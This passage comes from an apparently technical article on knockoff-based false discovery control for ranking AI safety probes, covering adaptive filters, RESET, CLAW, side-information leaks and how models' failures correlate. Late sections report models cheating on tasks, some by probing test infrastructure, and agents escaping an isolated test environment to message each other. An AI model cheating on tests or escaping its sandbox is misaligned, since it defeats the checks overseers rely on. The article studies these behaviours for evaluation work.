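The *additive filter* replaces the straight lines with smooth curves, one for the magnitude and one for each piece of side information. It could learn, for example, that the first few failures by earlier models matter a lot and additional ones hardly matter. The *random forest filter* averages many decision trees, so it can also learn how inputs combine, for example that a hazard category matters only for probes written as role-play.

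The *two-group filter* models whether each hypothesis is real, instead of the sign of its W statistic. It estimates the probability of a real effect from the side information, then updates it using the magnitude of W. Suppose that 50% of the probes with a bad history are real problems, compared with 5% of the others. Take one probe from each group, with W statistics of the same magnitude. If this magnitude is three times as likely for a real problem as for a null, the probability of a real problem rises from 50% to 75% for the probe with a bad history, and from 5% to about 14% for the other.

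The two-group filter has no labels showing which hypotheses are real, even among those it has discarded, so it fits its model with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm alternates between calculating each hypothesis's probability of being real under the current model and refitting the model using these probabilities. By default, the filter runs one round per discard. In practice, it keeps the hypotheses most likely to be both real and positive, since a real effect with a negative sign can't be flagged and only raises the estimate.

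All these models need some signs to learn from, so the two-group filter begins by discarding the 10% of hypotheses with the smallest magnitudes, or 100 probes in a battery of 1,000. The method's R package has the same default (adaptiveKnockoffs documentation, *adaptive_knockoff*, 2021). It also defaults to the additive filter, a target FDR of 0.1 and the estimate with the added 1.

Analysts should choose a filter before they see any results. Freestone and colleagues point out that someone who tries several filters and picks one after seeing its discoveries will generally lose the guarantee.

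### Simulations

Ren and Candès tested the filters in two simulations, each with 100 trials and target levels from 3% to 30%.

The first had 1,000 observations of 900 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of 150 of these features plus noise. These 150 real features were all among the first 300, mostly near the beginning. The side information was each feature's position in the list. The adaptive filters found many more of the real features than the ordinary filter did, and every method kept the FDR within its target.

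The adaptive filters also did much better than five methods based on p-values, including Benjamini–Hochberg and AdaPT, but this comparison favours knockoffs because the p-values came from a regression with nearly as many features as observations. Ren and Candès describe these p-values as low in quality. The comparison with the ordinary filter is more informative, since both filters used the same W statistics.

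The second simulation resembled a brain scan. It had 1,600 features arranged on a plane, and 201 of them, grouped in clusters, affected a yes-or-no outcome. There were only 1,000 observations, so Ren and Candès compared only knockoff methods. The side information was each feature's coordinates. The two-group and random forest filters again found many more real features than the ordinary filter. The logistic and additive filters did about as well as the ordinary one because their models were too simple to describe the clusters. All the filters kept the FDR within the target, so a poor model led to fewer discoveries but did not cause excess false alarms.

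In both simulations, real effects were common (about one feature in six and one in eight), and the side information closely matched their locations. An evaluator with 30 real problems among 1,000 probes and a patchy history can expect a smaller gain.

### Genetic data

Ren and Candès then applied the two-group filter to three genetic datasets, with a target level of 0.1. In each case they looked for genetic variants related to a trait in one population and used p-values from studies of other populations as side information. This is close to using other models' results to screen a new model.

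For Crohn's disease, they analysed the British data that Candès and colleagues had used to test the original model-X filter. For HDL and LDL cholesterol, they used a study of people born in northern Finland. They grouped the variants into clusters and tested one representative of each, because neighbouring variants are highly correlated.

| Trait | People | Clusters | Source of side information | Discoveries, earlier knockoff analysis | Discoveries, adaptive filter |
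|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 4,913 | 71,145 | East Asian and Belgian studies | 22.8 | 33.3 |
| HDL cholesterol | 4,700 | 59,005 | UK Biobank | 8 | 12.5 |
| LDL cholesterol | 4,682 | 59,005 | UK Biobank | 9.8 | 18.3 |

Ren and Candès made knockoff copies using the method from the earlier analysis by Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2018). The numbers for the adaptive filter are averages over 50 random sets of copies.

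The side information didn't have to measure exactly the same thing. For both types of cholesterol, it came from UK Biobank participants who reported having high cholesterol. Ren and Candès also used only the rank of each p-value, and assigned a p-value of 1 to variants the other studies had not covered. They reasoned that a variant nobody had recorded was unlikely to matter. That would be a poor assumption for a safety probe that has no history because it is new.

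These analyses used the less conservative estimate, without the added 1, so the theorem guarantees control only of the modified error rate. At $q = 0.1$, this rate adds 10 to the number of discoveries before dividing. If the lists always had their average length, the bound would allow about 13% of the Crohn's discoveries to be false, 15% of those for LDL and 18% of those for HDL. With the added 1, the filter could not have reported a list of fewer than 10 discoveries, and a list of 10 to 19 would have required a stretch with no negatives.

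Nobody knows which variants matter, so the longer lists alone do not show that the filter found more real effects. The simulations are better evidence for that.

The lists also changed from one set of copies to the next. Nine clusters appeared on the Crohn's list in all 50 runs, and another 31 appeared in at least 30% of runs. Reordering made some findings less stable. One LDL cluster on chromosome 1, also reported in the original Finnish study, appeared in 99% of runs in the earlier knockoff analysis but only 74% with the adaptive filter.

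### RESET: learning from half of the control wins

The adaptive filter learns slowly because it starts with the signs of the weakest hypotheses and gets one more sign each time it discards a hypothesis. It also has to keep updating its model. Freestone and colleagues propose a faster method, RESET (rescoring via estimating and training), which reveals part of the data at the start and trains on that part all at once.

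Suppose the target model did worse on 600 of 1,000 probes (target wins) and the reference model did worse on the other 400 (control wins). RESET flips a coin for each control win and puts about 200 of them into a training set. It mixes the other 200 with the 600 target wins and hides which are which. It then trains a machine learning model to distinguish the training set from the mixture, using the winning scores and the side information, and the model gives every probe a new score. The mixture contains all the target wins on truly unsafe probes, so a high score suggests a real problem.

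RESET then throws away the training set, reveals the remaining signs and applies the usual stopping rule in the order of the new scores. Because it has discarded about half of the control wins, each remaining one counts double:

$$\frac{2\,(1 + \text{control wins})}{\text{target wins}} \le q.$$

The earlier proof still works with this change. A null that stays in the mixture is now a target win with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. Hemerik bounds the starting value of the ratio $M$ by $c/(1-c)$, where $c$ is a null's probability of winning. The bound is 1 for a fair coin and 2 here, and the doubled estimate cancels the difference. The guarantee holds however badly the machine learning model performs.

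The coin flips must be independent. If RESET always put exactly half of the control wins into the training set, the size of that set would reveal how many control wins were left in the mixture. The signs of the nulls would then no longer be independent in a battery with only nulls.

Freestone and colleagues compared RESET with the adaptive filter in simulations based on those of Ren and Candès, using each method's default settings:

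- With 900 features and one piece of side information, RESET found more real effects at the higher target levels, and the adaptive filter found more at the lower ones. The adaptive filter's advantage was clearest with only 50 real effects and a 5% target.
- With two pieces of side information, RESET consistently found more. The adaptive filter did little better than the ordinary one, because its default additive model fits only straight lines when there are two or more pieces of side information.
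- With 10,000 features, 1,500 of them real, RESET was generally ahead but only equalled the adaptive filter at the 5% level.

RESET's weakness at low $q$ comes partly from the doubled estimate. Even with no control wins, it needs at least $2/q$ target wins to flag anything, while the adaptive filter needs $1/q$. At $q = 0.1$, RESET can't report a list shorter than 20. At $q = 0.2$ the minimum is ten, so it could not have flagged the seven probes in the example above. The adaptive filter therefore seems the better choice for a battery with few real problems.

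RESET is much faster than the adaptive filter on big problems. On a standard dataset for detecting peptides, RESET took an average of 17.7 minutes using 20 processor cores. Freestone and colleagues estimated that the adaptive filter would need 1.07 days with the additive model, 3.5 days with the logistic model, 34 days with the two-group model and 846 days with the random forest.

On 13 smaller peptide datasets, RESET generally made more discoveries than the adaptive filter's default version, which sometimes made fewer than the ordinary method with no side information. The filter's random forest version made about as many discoveries as RESET, which suggests that much of RESET's advantage in power comes from a more flexible model. Speed should matter less for a safety battery of 1,000 or 2,000 probes, about the size of Ren and Candès's simulations.

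RESET can also control false discovery exceedance, so an evaluator could ask, for example, for 90% confidence that no more than a tenth of the flags are false. Freestone and colleagues prove this guarantee under the same assumptions as the FDR guarantee. They consider the adaptive filter difficult to extend in this way, because the existing exceedance procedure works down from the top of the list, while the adaptive filter starts with the whole list and works up.

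The list RESET returns varies somewhat with its random coin flips. If the side information is useless, RESET can find less than a method that doesn't use it. Freestone and colleagues recommend choosing the side information in advance and checking its relevance without using the data under test. They leave an automatic fallback to future work.

### CLAW: putting side information into the scores

The adaptive filter and RESET both take the outcome of each contest as given and use side information only to rank the hypotheses. Another approach uses it to calculate the scores, so that it can also affect the outcomes. Zhao and Sun (2025) do this in *A Conformalized Empirical Bayes Method for Multiple Testing with Side Information* with a method called CLAW (conformalized locally adaptive weighting).

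For each hypothesis, CLAW needs a measurement $T_i$, a control measurement $\tilde T_i$ from the null distribution, and side information $S_i$. It estimates how common real effects are among hypotheses with similar side information, and what measurements they tend to produce. From this it builds a function $g(t, s)$ that estimates the odds that a measurement $t$ with side information $s$ comes from a null. The two scores are then

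$$u_i = g(T_i, S_i), \qquad \tilde u_i = g(\tilde T_i, S_i).$$

The filter favors the lower score, because low odds of being null are evidence of a real effect. The stopping rule is the same as the ordinary filter's.

The function $g$ can use all the data, but swapping any measurement with its control must not change it. Otherwise $g$ could give an advantage to the real measurements, and the contests would no longer be fair for nulls. CLAW therefore pools the measurements and controls when it estimates $g$. This adds one null per hypothesis, which makes real effects look half as common as they are, so Zhao and Sun correct for it. They prove that the FDR is at most $q$ for any number of hypotheses, even if the model behind $g$ is wrong, as long as null measurements are exchangeable with their controls and no contest ends in a tie.

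In one set of simulations, Zhao and Sun divided the hypotheses into two groups. Real effects raised the measurements in one group and lowered them in the other. CLAW found more real effects than any competing method in every setting and kept the FDR below its 5% target. The competing methods included Benjamini–Hochberg, run on the pooled data and on each group separately, but not the adaptive knockoff filter.

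CLAW could learn which direction counted as evidence in each group, which the adaptive filter could not do because the signs of its W statistics are fixed before it uses the side information. This advantage matters less when each safety probe produces a single failure rate, since a higher rate is always worse. It could matter more if a judge model scores each transcript on several dimensions and the informative dimensions differ by hazard.

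CLAW mainly requires at least one null measurement per hypothesis, from either a known null distribution or earlier experiments. Its basic theory also assumes that nulls have the same distribution whatever their side information, which would be unrealistic for a battery where difficult jailbreaks normally produce more failures than routine requests. Zhao and Sun say that each null measurement need only be exchangeable with its own control, which would let normal failure rates differ between probes. The no-ties condition is also awkward for safety probes, because two models given 50 runs each will often fail the same number of times.

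For regression problems, *Improve Power of Knockoffs with Annotation Information of Covariates* (2026) also puts side information into the importance scores. Its method, AnnoKn, adds existing knowledge about the function of genetic variants to an adaptive Lasso, which can penalise some features less than others. To keep the W statistics antisymmetric, the method has to give a promising feature and its copy the same reduced penalty.

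## Which side information is safe, and which breaks the guarantee?

As the proof in the last section showed, side information can be wrong without weakening the false discovery guarantee, as long as it provides no information about the signs of the null W statistics in the run under analysis.

### The exact promise

Let $U$ be the side information for the whole battery. With $n$ nulls, the sign symmetry that Ren and Candès assume means that every possible pattern $s$ of null signs has the same probability:

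$$P(\text{null signs} = s \mid U,\ |W|,\ \text{signs of real effects}) = \frac{1}{2^n}.$$

If this holds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)} \,\Big|\, U\right] \le q.$$

The guarantee therefore holds for the evaluator's actual history, not only on average over histories she might have had. The condition concerns only the null signs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well $U$ predicts the real effects.

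Freestone and colleagues prove their guarantee for RESET under a slightly weaker condition that lets a null win its contest less than half the time. This helps with the reference null, because a target model that is safer than its reference will tend to lose. These losses add negatives, which raise the estimate of false discoveries and make the filter more cautious.

### Wrong information and leaking information

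If the side information marks each of 100 null probes with the sign of its W statistic, an evaluator with $q = 0.1$ can discard the probes marked "minus" first. About 50 probes have positive signs, so the filter stops when four negatives are left and the estimate is (1 + 4)/50 = 0.1. It then falsely flags all 50 positives. Without the leak, the filter would flag anything only about once in 1,000 tries.

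Real leaks are usually partial. Suppose that a battery has 1,000 null probes, that half have each mark, and that each mark matches the hidden sign with some fixed probability. If the evaluator again discards the "minus" probes first, the chance of a false alarm is as follows:

| Marks that match the sign | Chance of any false alarm (target 10%) |
|---|---|
| 50% (no leak) | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 14% |
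| 90% | nearly 80% |
| 100% | practically 100% |

A weak leak looks harmless here only because the battery has no real problems. Real problems add positives, which let the filter stop earlier and flag more nulls. Suppose it stops with 300 positives and 29 negatives, all marked "plus". The filter estimates the false share of its flags as (29 + 1)/300, or 0.1. If 70% of the nulls marked "plus" have positive signs, though, we would expect about 68 positive nulls alongside the 29 negative ones, so about 23% of the flags are false. Deng and Fu's bound for unfair coin flips gives the same figure.

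Wrong side information affects only power, and usually only slightly if the filter can learn to ignore it. Li, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer learning in genome-wide association studies with knockoffs*, simulated three populations with 500 variables each, 60 of them with real effects. They searched one population at a target FDR of 10%, using side information from the other two. Even when the real effects in that population were entirely different from those in the others, the adaptive filter had no visible loss of power compared with the ordinary filter. A simpler rule that mixed the outside scores into the magnitudes with a preset weight did lose power.

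In *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues (2019) also found that, among methods that use p-values, those with side information did no worse than the classic ones, even when that information was random. But using side information can make results worse, as it did for the adaptive filter on some of the peptide datasets.

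Where the outside information enters the analysis also matters. When Li and colleagues pooled the data from all three populations and ran the ordinary filter, the FDR exceeded its target because the filter reported variables that mattered in any of the populations. An evaluator who averages other models' failures into the target model's score would make the same mistake and attribute those models' failures to the target.

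### Which sources leak?

For a single null probe, the evaluator can ask whether, given the side information, the target's and the reference's results were equally likely to have been swapped. If they weren't, the side information reveals something about which result is the target's.

| Side information | Does it leak? | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard category, author or length of the probe | No | As it is |
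| Another model's separately sampled results on the same fixed probes | No | As it is |
| The reference model's score in the current comparison | Yes | A separate run of the reference |
| An earlier run of the target model | Only if it counts towards the current score | New responses for the current score |
| Other models' results on the same sampled prompts, when the null concerns the whole prompt population | It can | Results on different prompts |
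| Scores from a judge call that also covers the target or the reference | It can | Separate judge calls |
| Anything chosen after seeing the results | It can | A choice made in advance |

The reasons below apply the theorem's condition to safety probes, for which no published experiment has yet tested these cases.

**Another model's results.** Suppose the target and the reference both have a true failure rate of 10% on a fixed probe. Another model, trained on much of the same data as the target, fails 20 of its 50 runs. That result doesn't help predict whether the target or the reference will fail more of its own 50 runs, so the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

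Shared training data can give two models the same weaknesses. If a shared weakness raises the target's true failure rate above the reference's, the probe is a real effect, not a null. The guarantee doesn't restrict how well side information can predict such probes, and the reason for using side information is to find them. If the shared weakness leaves the two true rates equal, it doesn't affect the sign.

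**The reference model's own score** predicts the sign even when the two models have the same true failure rate. Again let both rates be 10%, with 50 runs each. If the reference failed only twice, the probability of a positive sign (the target failing more often) is 96%, leaving ties aside. If the reference failed nine times, the probability is 2.5%.

The filter also uses the magnitude of W, which makes this leak worse. If the reference failed twice and the two counts differ by three, the target must have failed five times, because a count can't be negative, so the sign of W is certain.

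The combined number of failures is safe because swapping the two results doesn't change it. If the models failed 10 times in total and their counts differ by four, one failed seven times and the other three. For a null with equal true rates, either could be the target. Freestone and colleagues use similar reasoning for peptides. A shuffled decoy is as long as the real peptide, so length is safe too.

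**An earlier run of the target** may be the best predictor available, and it is safe if the evaluator computes the current score only from newly sampled responses. The earlier run then gives information about the target's true failure rate, but not about luck in the new run. If the evaluator adds the old failures to the new ones, or if the system returns stored responses, the current score includes the old run's luck and the side information leaks.

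A difficulty rating averaged over all models has the same problem if the average includes the target's current results. Li and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for any weights based only on outside data. For weights that also use the target's data, their proof requires every variable that is null in the target population to be null in all the others, because it swaps a null variable with its knockoff copy in every population at once, and the swap must change nothing in any of them. In their simulations, the FDR stayed at or below the chosen level with such weights even when the populations differed, so violating this requirement may do little harm. But safety evaluators could hardly assume that any behaviour absent from the new model is absent from all the older ones.

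**The same sampled prompts.** Suppose a probe consists of 50 prompts drawn from a large pool that is half role-play and half technical questions. The target fails 20% of the role-play prompts and none of the technical ones. The reference fails 20% of the technical prompts and none of the role-play ones. Each fails 10% of the pool overall, so the null hypothesis that their failure rates over the whole pool are equal is true.

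By chance, the draw contains 30 role-play prompts and 20 technical ones. Excluding ties, the target will now do worse than the reference 79% of the time. Another model that is weak on role-play will also fail more often than usual on this draw, so its high failure count is evidence that the target's sign is positive.

The target does perform worse than the reference on these 50 prompts, so if the null concerned only them, the effect would be real and a flag would be correct. The other model's results are therefore safe to use for a null about fixed prompts but can break the guarantee for a null about the pool. Evaluators commonly give every model the same prompts, so the simplest solution is to define the null for those prompts, though a flag then applies only to them.

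A similar leak can affect null hypotheses about prompt features, such as the hypothesis that a claim of a manager's approval doesn't matter. Ren and Candès note that sign symmetry holds if each feature and its knockoff copy remain swappable given the side information. They may not remain swappable if the side information is another model's results on the same prompts, because those results depend on the original features but not on their copies. Using new prompts for the other model avoids the problem. Li and colleagues likewise had separate data for each population.

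A judge model that reads several models' answers in one call may rate them by contrast. If it happens to be too harsh on the target's answer, it may be too lenient on the others. Low failure scores for the other models would then be some evidence that the target's sign is positive. All the scores from that call share the judge's random errors, even if the models generated their answers independently.

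Shared noise can also correlate the signs of different probes. If a judge's strictness towards the target varies between sessions, each null sign may be equally likely to be positive or negative, but the null signs will tend to match each other. The signs of the first few discarded probes then help predict the rest, and the adaptive filter uses those signs to choose its order.

*Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) shows that such dependence can break the guarantee even with the ordinary filter. When null scores are normally distributed and share the same positive pairwise correlation, the FDR approaches one half as the number of hypotheses grows, however small the correlation. Even fair signs and zero correlations don't ensure the guarantee. The paper constructs null scores that are symmetric and pairwise uncorrelated but produce an FDR arbitrarily close to 1.

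**Information chosen or trained on the results.** In the earlier example, a battery of 20 null probes had a 3.4% chance of a false alarm at $q = 0.2$, whatever order the evaluator fixed in advance. If she instead tries 20 unrelated pieces of side information on the same results, each giving its own order, and reports whichever one produces flags, the chance rises to about 35%. This happens because her choice among them depends on the signs, even though each piece is safe by itself.

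A less obvious form of this problem occurs in proteomics. *Rescoring Peptide Spectrum Matches* describes Percolator, a popular tool that trains a classifier to rank matches between spectra and peptides. The classifier learns from decoy matches, labeled as errors, and high-scoring matches to real peptides, labeled as correct. Freestone and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on particular decoys tends to rank them below wrong matches to real peptides. Counting the same decoys afterwards would underestimate the errors, so RESET discards the decoys it trained on.

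Percolator uses cross-validation to limit overfitting, but Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* that this kind of reranking can still compromise FDR control in practice. The adaptive filter also learns from signs, but only those of hypotheses it has already discarded and can no longer flag.

### Rules an evaluator can check

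1. **Freeze the side information before the target's first run.** Save it in a dated file with the null, the ordering method and the target level. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, state their version of the guarantee for "any fixed side information".
2. **Check where the prompts came from.** Freezing does not help if the null concerns a prompt population and other models have already answered the prompts that the target will get. In that case, use their results on different prompts.
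3. **Trace every number back to its runs.** Exclude anything calculated from the scores in the current comparison, unless it would stay the same if the target and the reference traded places.
4. **Score the other models in separate judge calls.** Neither the target's nor the reference's answers should appear in those calls.

After the run, the evaluator can also look for evidence of a leak. For methods based on p-values, *Fast and covariate-adaptive method amplifies detection power in large-scale multiple hypothesis testing* recommends drawing a separate histogram of p-values for each range of the side information. With a knockoff filter, she can instead compare the numbers of positive and negative signs within each group.

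Real problems should add positives, so a large excess of negatives is suspicious. Suppose 200 probes with a clean history have 60 positive signs and 140 negative ones. Fair coin flips would produce at least 140 negatives less than once in ten million tries. One possible innocent explanation is that the target is safer than the reference on many of these probes. The evaluator should use this check only to decide whether to trust the result, not to choose new side information for the same run.

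Another check is to plant hypotheses that are known to be null. Wen and colleagues describe how proteomics researchers do this with *entrapment* peptides, which usually come from species that should not be in the sample. The software cannot distinguish them from ordinary candidates. If there are as many planted peptides as original ones, each planted peptide on the list indicates about two false discoveries, one planted and one original. Researchers often forget to double the count, and only three of the 17 published studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed used entrapment correctly.

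The evaluator could plant null probes in a safety battery by secretly replacing the target's results on some probes with results from a second run of the reference model. This would expose a leak from the reference's score. It could miss a leak through shared prompts, because both runs have the same weaknesses and an unlucky draw of prompts would affect them equally.

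## How much do other models' results reveal about a new one?

Safe side information preserves the false discovery guarantee, but it adds discoveries only if the new model tends to fail the same probes as other models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that models' errors overlap, often substantially. Most used questions with known right answers, so they give only indirect evidence about safety probes.

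### How often models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

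*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. It sorts them into five performance bands and compares each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the higher bands made more similar mistakes.

To order probes, an evaluator needs to know whether two models fail the same items. The correlation between their errors measures this. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail exactly the same items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it for 15 models from nine developers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used 15 open-weight models and claims that were true or false.

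| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The last row is for simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. For the models' written verdicts, the average correlation was 0.25.

Even a correlation of 0.25 is quite useful for ordering probes. If two models fail a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then, as Gorbett and colleagues set out,

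$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose that a new model is unsafe on 30 of 1,000 probes and that an older model failed 100 of them. The 30 unsafe probes then divide as follows:

| Correlation | Among the 100 the older model failed | Among the 900 it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 7 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the new model is ten times as likely to be unsafe on a probe that the older model failed as on one it passed. But the correlation could be lower for safety probes, because failures on them are rarer than wrong answers in these studies.

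The overlap may also be lopsided. In *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026), pairs of models failed together a median of 57% more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The data fitted a nested pattern, in which the weaker model also fails about 84% of the items that the stronger one fails. If safety failures nest in the same way, a safer new model will fail mostly on probes that older models also failed, but it will pass many of the probes that they failed.

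### Level and ranking

Other models' results contain two kinds of information. A model's *level* is how often it fails overall, and the *ranking* is which probes it fails most. Only the ranking helps a filter decide what to discard first. An invented example with four probes shows the difference:

| | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | Probe D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
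| New model 1 | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| New model 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |

The older model's failures are in exactly the same order as new model 1's, but their level is ten times as high. They are at the same level as new model 2's but in the reverse order.

Item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, separates the two. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, adds a number for the test-taker to a number for the item:

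$$\log\frac{P(\text{model } m \text{ fails item } i)}{P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } i)} = a_m + b_i.$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's level and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. If these two terms fully explained the results, the probes would have the same difficulty ranking for every model, and a long history of other models' results would reveal it almost perfectly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a third term because models also differ in which items are relatively easy for them. It places models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of a correct answer.

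Models can cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate on the list, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, so the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

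Gemini 3.8 Flash's average of 62.8% means that it cheated at least once in 16 or more of the 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% means that its rate can have reached 20% in at most one. Astra therefore cheated rarely or never in most of the scenarios where Flash cheated. Flash's results could still be good side information for Astra if Astra's few cheats came in the scenarios where Flash cheats most, but we can't tell from the averages whether they did. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes results for each model and environment, so an evaluator could check the ranking at that coarser level.

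A model's level also depends on the hazard. According to Faisal, the order of the models reverses for indirect prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest against these attacks.

### Predicting individual results

*Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates 41 models' skills from their answers to some mathematics questions, then uses the skills that new questions require to predict which ones each model will get right. It scores these predictions by AUC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was above 0.81 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 across benchmarks. Because the paper calculates the AUC separately for each model, a model's overall accuracy cannot inflate it. However, the method also uses the model's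 own answers to other questions, and the only similar information an adaptive filter has is the signs of the probes it has already discarded.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated the properties of each item from one group of models and used those estimates to test ten others. On most of the six safety benchmarks, at most a fifth of the items were enough to rank the ten new models almost as the full benchmark did (a rank correlation above 0.90). The study ranked models, not probes, but doing so with so few items would be hard if items behaved very differently for each new model.

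*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Three factors (strictness of refusals, truthfulness, and behaviour in contexts such as health) explained 77% of the variation between models' benchmark-level abilities. Yet among 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not tell apart on any benchmark, the median pair disagreed on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of that disagreement is noise, because each model answered each item only once and repeated answers do not always match.

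The same analysis gives a reason to choose older models that are about as cautious as the new one. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between -0.67 and -0.77. Results from very cautious models would therefore rank probes for needless refusal near the top and probes for harmful compliance near the bottom, which is the wrong order for a permissive new model.

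### Do unsafe behaviours carry over?

Some unsafe behaviours appear in nearly every model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks. Without an instruction against cheating, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. These totals justify including probes for cheating in the battery, but an evaluator needs the results for each task to order the probes.

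The strictest instruction lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% and shifted the remaining cheating from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. Past results collected under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same tasks under another.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) offers more direct evidence of transfer. Its forecasters predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset will make a model misbehave. Some received a table showing how weaker models behaved after training on the same dataset, but not how the target model behaved. The table improved the AUC of every frontier forecaster on 426 test cases. Because the weaker models and the target had the same fine-tuning data, this result may overstate how much transfer an evaluator can expect between models with different training.

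The null also affects which shared failures are useful. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool missed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics benchmark, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. If a battery has a similar core of probes that every model fails, those probes are easy discoveries under a fixed-tolerance null but mostly not discoveries under a reference null, because the reference model fails them too. Better side information for a reference null is how much more often other models failed a probe than the reference model did in a separate earlier run.

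### Which models, and how much detail?

The choice of models can matter more than their number. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models' deviations on 62 tasks. The patterns of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other, but their correlations with models outside the group were below 0.20. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that more diverse pairs of models tended to fail together less. The association was modest, and one of its three versions was not clearly different from zero.

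It is less clear whether the strongest models are harder to predict. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared 12 models on commonsense questions that tempt them to focus on the wrong detail. The weaker open-weight models failed largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to every other model. This may partly be due to the similarity measure, which divides the number of questions both models failed by the number that at least one failed. A model with 5 failures can score at most 0.1 against a model with 50, even if all 5 are shared, which would be a perfect overlap for the purpose of ordering probes.

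*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores from the available ones, found that prediction error varied about 40-fold across 84 models. Other models' results are therefore likely to be a good guide to some new models and a poor guide to others. An evaluator can account for this by giving the filter separate failure counts for, say, the target's predecessors and other developers' models, and letting it learn which are more informative.

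The history should also be as detailed as possible. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on families of four similar prompts, with six runs of each prompt. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, one prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which produced 78 failed runs, while the other three prompts produced 11 in total. Recording only each family's average would lose most of this information.

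### Behaviours that no earlier model has shown

Other models' results help least when the target model does something new. No other model has failed the probe that detects the new behaviour, so its past results look the same as those of the hundreds of probes that no model fails.

New abilities make this more likely, because older models may have passed a probe only because they lacked the ability to fail it. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Any model too weak to escape would have passed a probe for this kind of coordination.

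The adaptive filter makes the problem worse because it learns to discard probes with a clean history early. This is right on average, but it can miss unsafe probes that have a clean history. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, the older model passed 900 probes, including 14 of the 30 unsafe ones. If the filter discarded all 900 first, it could never flag those 14, however badly the target did on them.

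The filters of Ren and Candès are less extreme because they also use the magnitude of W. With the two-group filter, for example, a probe that the older model passed would need evidence about 12 times as strong to reach the same probability of being a real problem. The evidence would probably be strong enough if the target failed 45 of 50 runs and the reference failed none. It might not be if the target failed 6 runs and the reference failed 1, and early signs of a new behaviour may well look like that.

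An evaluator can reduce the cost in several ways, provided she decides on them before the run:

- **Separate "passed" from "could not have failed".** Side information can record whether older models were capable of the behaviour, and whether anyone has run the probe on them at all.
- **Run a second filter on the probes with a clean history**, ordered by magnitude alone. With a target level of $q/2$ for each list, the FDR of the combined list is at most $q$. However, at $q = 0.1$ each filter then needs at least 20 positives to flag anything, so a handful of new behaviours would still go unflagged.
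- **Read the transcripts of the largest failures with a clean history**, whether or not the filter flags them. These extra cases have no false discovery guarantee, so she should report them separately.

Most of this loss occurs with the first model to show a new behaviour. Its failures then become part of the history for the next model. They will count for more if the evaluator counts recent models' failures separately than if she adds one failure to a total over 54 older models.

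## How could a knockoff for a safety probe be built?

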